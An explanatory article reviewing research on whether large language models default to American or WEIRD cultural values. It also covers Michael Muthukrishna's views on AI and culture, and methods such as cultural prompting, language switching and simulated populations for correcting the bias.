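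Naming the United States in the prompt changed the model's state less than naming any other country did, in all three models, including the Chinese one, Qwen. The change was about half the average for countries outside the English-speaking world in Llama and Gemma, and about three quarters of it in Qwen. So when the prompt names no country, a model's state is closest to the one it has when the prompt names the United States. The models' advice followed the same pattern. When the prompt named no country, the advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries.

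Arif and colleagues also tested whether the models represent similar cultures in similar ways. They averaged a model's internal states for each country and calculated the distance between every pair of countries. For the 43 countries also in the WVS, they compared the 903 distances between them with the distances between people's survey answers. The correlations were .34 for Llama, .28 for Gemma and .52 for Qwen. They fell to .25, .23 and .44 after the team controlled for geography, so the models reflect some cultural similarities that geography doesn't explain.

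Arif and colleagues calculated the survey distances in this comparison from national averages on 33 questions and the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, rather than using CFST, so the distances don't reflect disagreement within countries. The models' distances agreed better with one another (.70 to .86) than with the survey distances. The team suggests that this agreement between models comes from the way the training texts describe countries, which may differ from how people in those countries see themselves. Even so, a model can evidently contain some information about cultural differences and still give American answers by default.

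### Models released in 2026

In the interview *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, MacAndrew (2026) reports that Atari's team has repeated its analysis with newer models and found largely the same results, but gives no figures or model names. More detailed evidence comes from a study of everyday norms, which are more specific than the values in the WVS. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5 and three models released in 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They compared the models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people, most of them students, in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, including flirting, talking and reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations.

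Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to rate the 150 combinations without naming a society, and also to estimate the average ratings in each of the 90 societies. On these everyday norms, the default ratings of three models were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. When the team compared the default ratings with people's actual ratings, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness.

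The models were not very accurate about other societies either. They underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. For the average situation, the correlation between their estimates and the real ratings across societies was only .23 to .33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

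As in *Which Humans?*, development was a good predictor, with the models making smaller errors for societies with a higher Human Development Index (correlations between −.52 and −.77). But people in more developed societies also tended to give less unusual ratings and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and both tendencies were associated with smaller errors. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for them, most, and in some cases all, of the link with development disappeared.

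## What Muthukrishna says about AI and culture, and whether the bias can be corrected

Muthukrishna has spoken about AI several times since 2023, mostly in connection with intelligence, art and schools. He is not known to have commented publicly on whose values language models carry. The closest known statement is in a 2025 paper on education, which names "algorithmic bias" as one of AI's risks. His other remarks give some idea of how he might approach the question.

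### Culture as software

Muthukrishna's book *A Theory of Everyone* came out in September 2023. The first half sets out the theory of cultural evolution, and the second applies it to problems such as inequality, the design of the internet and how to "work with AI", as he put it in a February 2024 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Is there a grand unified theory of everyone?*

In that interview, and in Mindscape's *Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone*, from around the time of the book's release, he used ChatGPT to explain human intelligence. He said nobody could learn how ChatGPT works by examining its processors, because the answer is in the software. He thinks human intelligence likewise comes mostly from the culture people have learned, including numbers, reading and ways of reasoning, and much less from the brain itself.

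One of his examples comes from the psychologist Alexander Luria, who worked in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s, when schooling was just arriving there. Luria told people that bears are white where it snows and that it snows in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. People with schooling said white, while people without it said they couldn't know, or guessed brown because they had once seen a brown bear. Muthukrishna told Clearer Thinking that his own team found much the same in southern Africa, with a question about a place where people make boats out of sand. He argues that reasoning from a made-up premise takes training, and that psychologists mistake it for human nature because nearly everyone they test has been to school.

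Atari and colleagues make a similar complaint about claims of "human-level" AI. If Muthukrishna is right, a model trained mainly on the writing of people with years of schooling will pick up their habits of thought along with their opinions. But he did not draw that conclusion on Mindscape, where ChatGPT served only as a comparison.

*Embracing the Future of Humanity with Art & Artificial Intelligence* (Templeton World Charity Foundation, August 2023) reported on a London event where Muthukrishna shared a panel with Agnieszka Pilat, an artist who paints with the help of robots. Pilat, not Muthukrishna, made the remark that sounds like a statement about bias. She called machine-learning models "totally skewed", on the grounds that AI lives on the internet and people don't. Muthukrishna talked about art. He said that if history ran a second time, people would probably rediscover atoms and the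 periodic table, but "I don't think we would get back Mozart". He allowed that generative AI might come up with some of what artists do when they borrow from one another and try to stand out.

In *A Theory of Everyone* (2024), a UNSW Centre for Ideas lecture in Sydney, Muthukrishna described AI as a product of many minds, invented because people specialize and each solve a small part of a problem. He also thinks that people in a multicultural society should "judge one another", so that they can borrow whatever works in other communities. By that reasoning, a chatbot that drew users everywhere towards the same values would do harm, because it would leave fewer differences to learn from. A chatbot that only repeated its users' local values wouldn't help much either. Both points about chatbots are inferences from his theory, not claims he made himself.

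### Local culture in schools

Muthukrishna's most developed argument about AI and local culture is in *AI Can Revolutionise Education but Technology Is Not Enough*, written with Dai and colleagues (2025). They argue that AI could greatly improve education and narrow its gaps, but only if governments also change the system around the technology. They name three mistakes that have ruined national programmes: treating technology as the whole solution, neglecting infrastructure and teachers, and failing to adapt to local conditions.

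Their evidence comes from earlier attempts to put computers in schools. One Laptop Per Child, which supplied cheap laptops to children in poorer countries, mostly failed. Uruguay's Plan Ceibal was the exception, and LSE's summary *AI in education* (July 2025) attributes its success to combining technology with teacher training and institutional reform.

The paper's success story is Estonia, which Muthukrishna had visited the week before his Mindscape interview. When Soviet rule ended in 1991, he said, only half the country had a telephone. A programme called Tiger Leap later gave pupils computers, connected them to the internet and trained their teachers. Schools could experiment, and what worked spread across the country. He said Estonia was now testing a system in which pupils learn new material at home and practise it at school, where the teacher helps them use the internet and AI.

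The education paper lists three risks: digital exclusion, algorithmic bias and widening inequality. "Algorithmic bias" covers unfairness by sex or race as well as by culture, so its inclusion is weak evidence of what Muthukrishna thinks about WEIRD values in language models. The paper's argument about local culture is mostly about how schools adopt AI. For example, an AI tutor that matched a country's values could still fail there if nobody had trained the teachers.

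### His roles in AI

Muthukrishna's research topics include how AI can "cooperate with and enhance human capabilities", according to LSE's *Professor Michael Muthukrishna*. He founded the London School of Artificial Intelligence and LSE Culturalytik, which offers organizations scientific tools for dealing with cultural diversity. LSE says he is also chief science adviser to the AI startup Electric Twin.

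Entrepreneur UK's *Future Tested First* describes Electric Twin as a London company that builds synthetic populations and tools to simulate human behaviour, so that leaders can test decisions before they make them. Its co-founder Ben Warner advised the British government during the COVID-19 pandemic, when decision-makers sometimes had to act without the data they needed. Cultural bias matters to such a business because simulated Egyptians who answer like Americans would mislead any client who wanted to know about Egypt. Muthukrishna's post there also gives him an interest in the success of simulated populations, which is relevant to any comments he makes about their accuracy.

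He also edited the best-known study of how to correct the bias, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, for the journal PNAS Nexus, which published it in September 2024. As editor, he thought the paper fit to publish, but he doesn't necessarily agree with its conclusions.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

The simplest correction is cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. Anyone can do it, in any language, without retraining the model. An earlier test with GPT-3 in five countries found that the model still misrepresented local values, but Yan Tao and three colleagues later tested the method on a much larger scale in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*.

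They asked five versions of GPT the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. To reduce the effect of wording, they used ten variants of the instruction with every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn before they could try more than one. They then measured how far each set of answers was from the country's real position on the map.

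| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country helped in most cases, and the three newer models gained the most. The paper's abstract reports the share of countries for which a model improved, which is a poor measure of how much the method helps. GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o, but its average distance fell by only 12%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average distance was still 1.57, about the distance between its default answers and Uruguay.

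The averages also hide some extreme cases. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could evidently reproduce Jordanian values well but didn't until prompted. For Finland the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. These increases are too large to be explained by the defaults being so close that they had almost no room to improve. GPT-4o's representation of Finnish values seems to be much less accurate than its default answers. For Taiwan, the distance was already 2.40 and rose to 3.94.

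A Jordanian should therefore name their country and a Finn should not, but neither could know this without checking survey data. The method also depends on what the model has learned about a country, and Eriksson and colleagues found large gaps even in models from 2026.

Tao and colleagues caution that a model's answers to a survey may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use, such as helping someone write an email to a colleague in Amman. They worry about this kind of use because a model's leanings could make people's messages express more trust, or more support for gender equality, than the writers intended. Earlier research found that writing with a language model can also temporarily shift the writer's own opinions.

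### Changing the language

Tao and colleagues cite research on 14 countries and languages in which writing to a model in the local language did not make its answers reflect local values. The method is also imprecise, because Arabic, English and Spanish are each spoken in many countries with different values.

A model that is good at a language also may not represent the values of the people who speak it. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with national survey data, and found no consistent relationship between a model's ability in a language and its match with the speakers' values.

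Language does change the answers, though. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports a test in which models assessed a friend's depression from the same information in English and in Chinese. In English, they judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found the same difference in people. Cultural prompts also affected the assessments, but the effect depended on the model. A bilingual person could therefore get different medical advice by switching languages, even without asking for a cultural perspective.

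Developers can also train a model further on text from a particular culture. This can bring the model closer to that culture's values, but few organizations can afford it. Tao and colleagues cite AI Sweden, which released a Swedish version of GPT, and the Japanese government, which began work on a Japanese counterpart to ChatGPT.

### Simulating many people instead of one

Tao and colleagues' test of cultural prompting also can't show whether a model captures disagreement within a country, because they asked it to answer as an average person and compared its answers with a national average. Muthukrishna's 2020 paper made the same objection to Hofstede's scores, and it is a serious one for a country as diverse as India.

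One possible approach is to use WVS data to construct many simulated respondents with different values and have the model answer as each of them. This would be closer to how CFST treats a country, as a distribution of beliefs. But it would need good survey data, and the WVS has thin coverage of Africa and the Middle East. Reproducing answers to other WVS questions would also be an easier test than predicting something the survey never asked about.

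More detail about each simulated person doesn't guarantee better answers. DAPLab, a computer science group at Columbia University, built "digital twins" of more than 2,000 real people from their answers to over 500 questions and tested the twins in 19 domains. The twins captured some of the differences between people but were poor at predicting exactly what an individual would say. Richer descriptions also made the simulated answers more politically progressive than they should have been. Any company that simulates populations with language models has to deal with the same problem, though these tests did not include Electric Twin's products.

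### Cultural fit and human rights

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), Ke Zhou, Marios Constantinides and Daniele Quercia question the assumption that matching local values more closely improves a model. They put WVS questions to five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen) and measured how closely the answers matched those of WEIRD countries. They also checked whether the answers conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with three regional charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa. The models less aligned with WEIRD values, such as BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights, particularly on gender and equality. For example, some models agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

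The difference is small, and five models are too few to show that cultural variety caused it. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, was not trained on human ratings, as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were. Such training discourages offensive answers whatever their cultural origin. The two measures also overlap. People in WEIRD countries tend to give more egalitarian answers about women, so a model that gives less egalitarian answers will often count as both less WEIRD and worse on human rights. The regional charters reduce the risk of judging everyone by a Western standard, but they don't remove this overlap.

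Describing a view is also different from holding it. A researcher who asks a model to predict how Egyptians would answer a question about wives and husbands wants the real distribution of answers, including those that conflict with human rights. Someone who asks the same model for marriage advice should not get the majority opinion presented as the model's own. Egyptians also disagree with one another, and a woman in Cairo who rejects the majority opinion gains nothing from a model that has adapted to it.

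Even so, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia have identified a real conflict, because a model that reproduced every population's values exactly would also reproduce its prejudices. They consider Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles that could include human rights. They expect this to resolve the conflict only partly, which seems right. A developer could let a model follow local custom on gifts and greetings and hold it to fixed principles on equality, but in many places local custom also governs whom a daughter may marry, which is a matter of equality.
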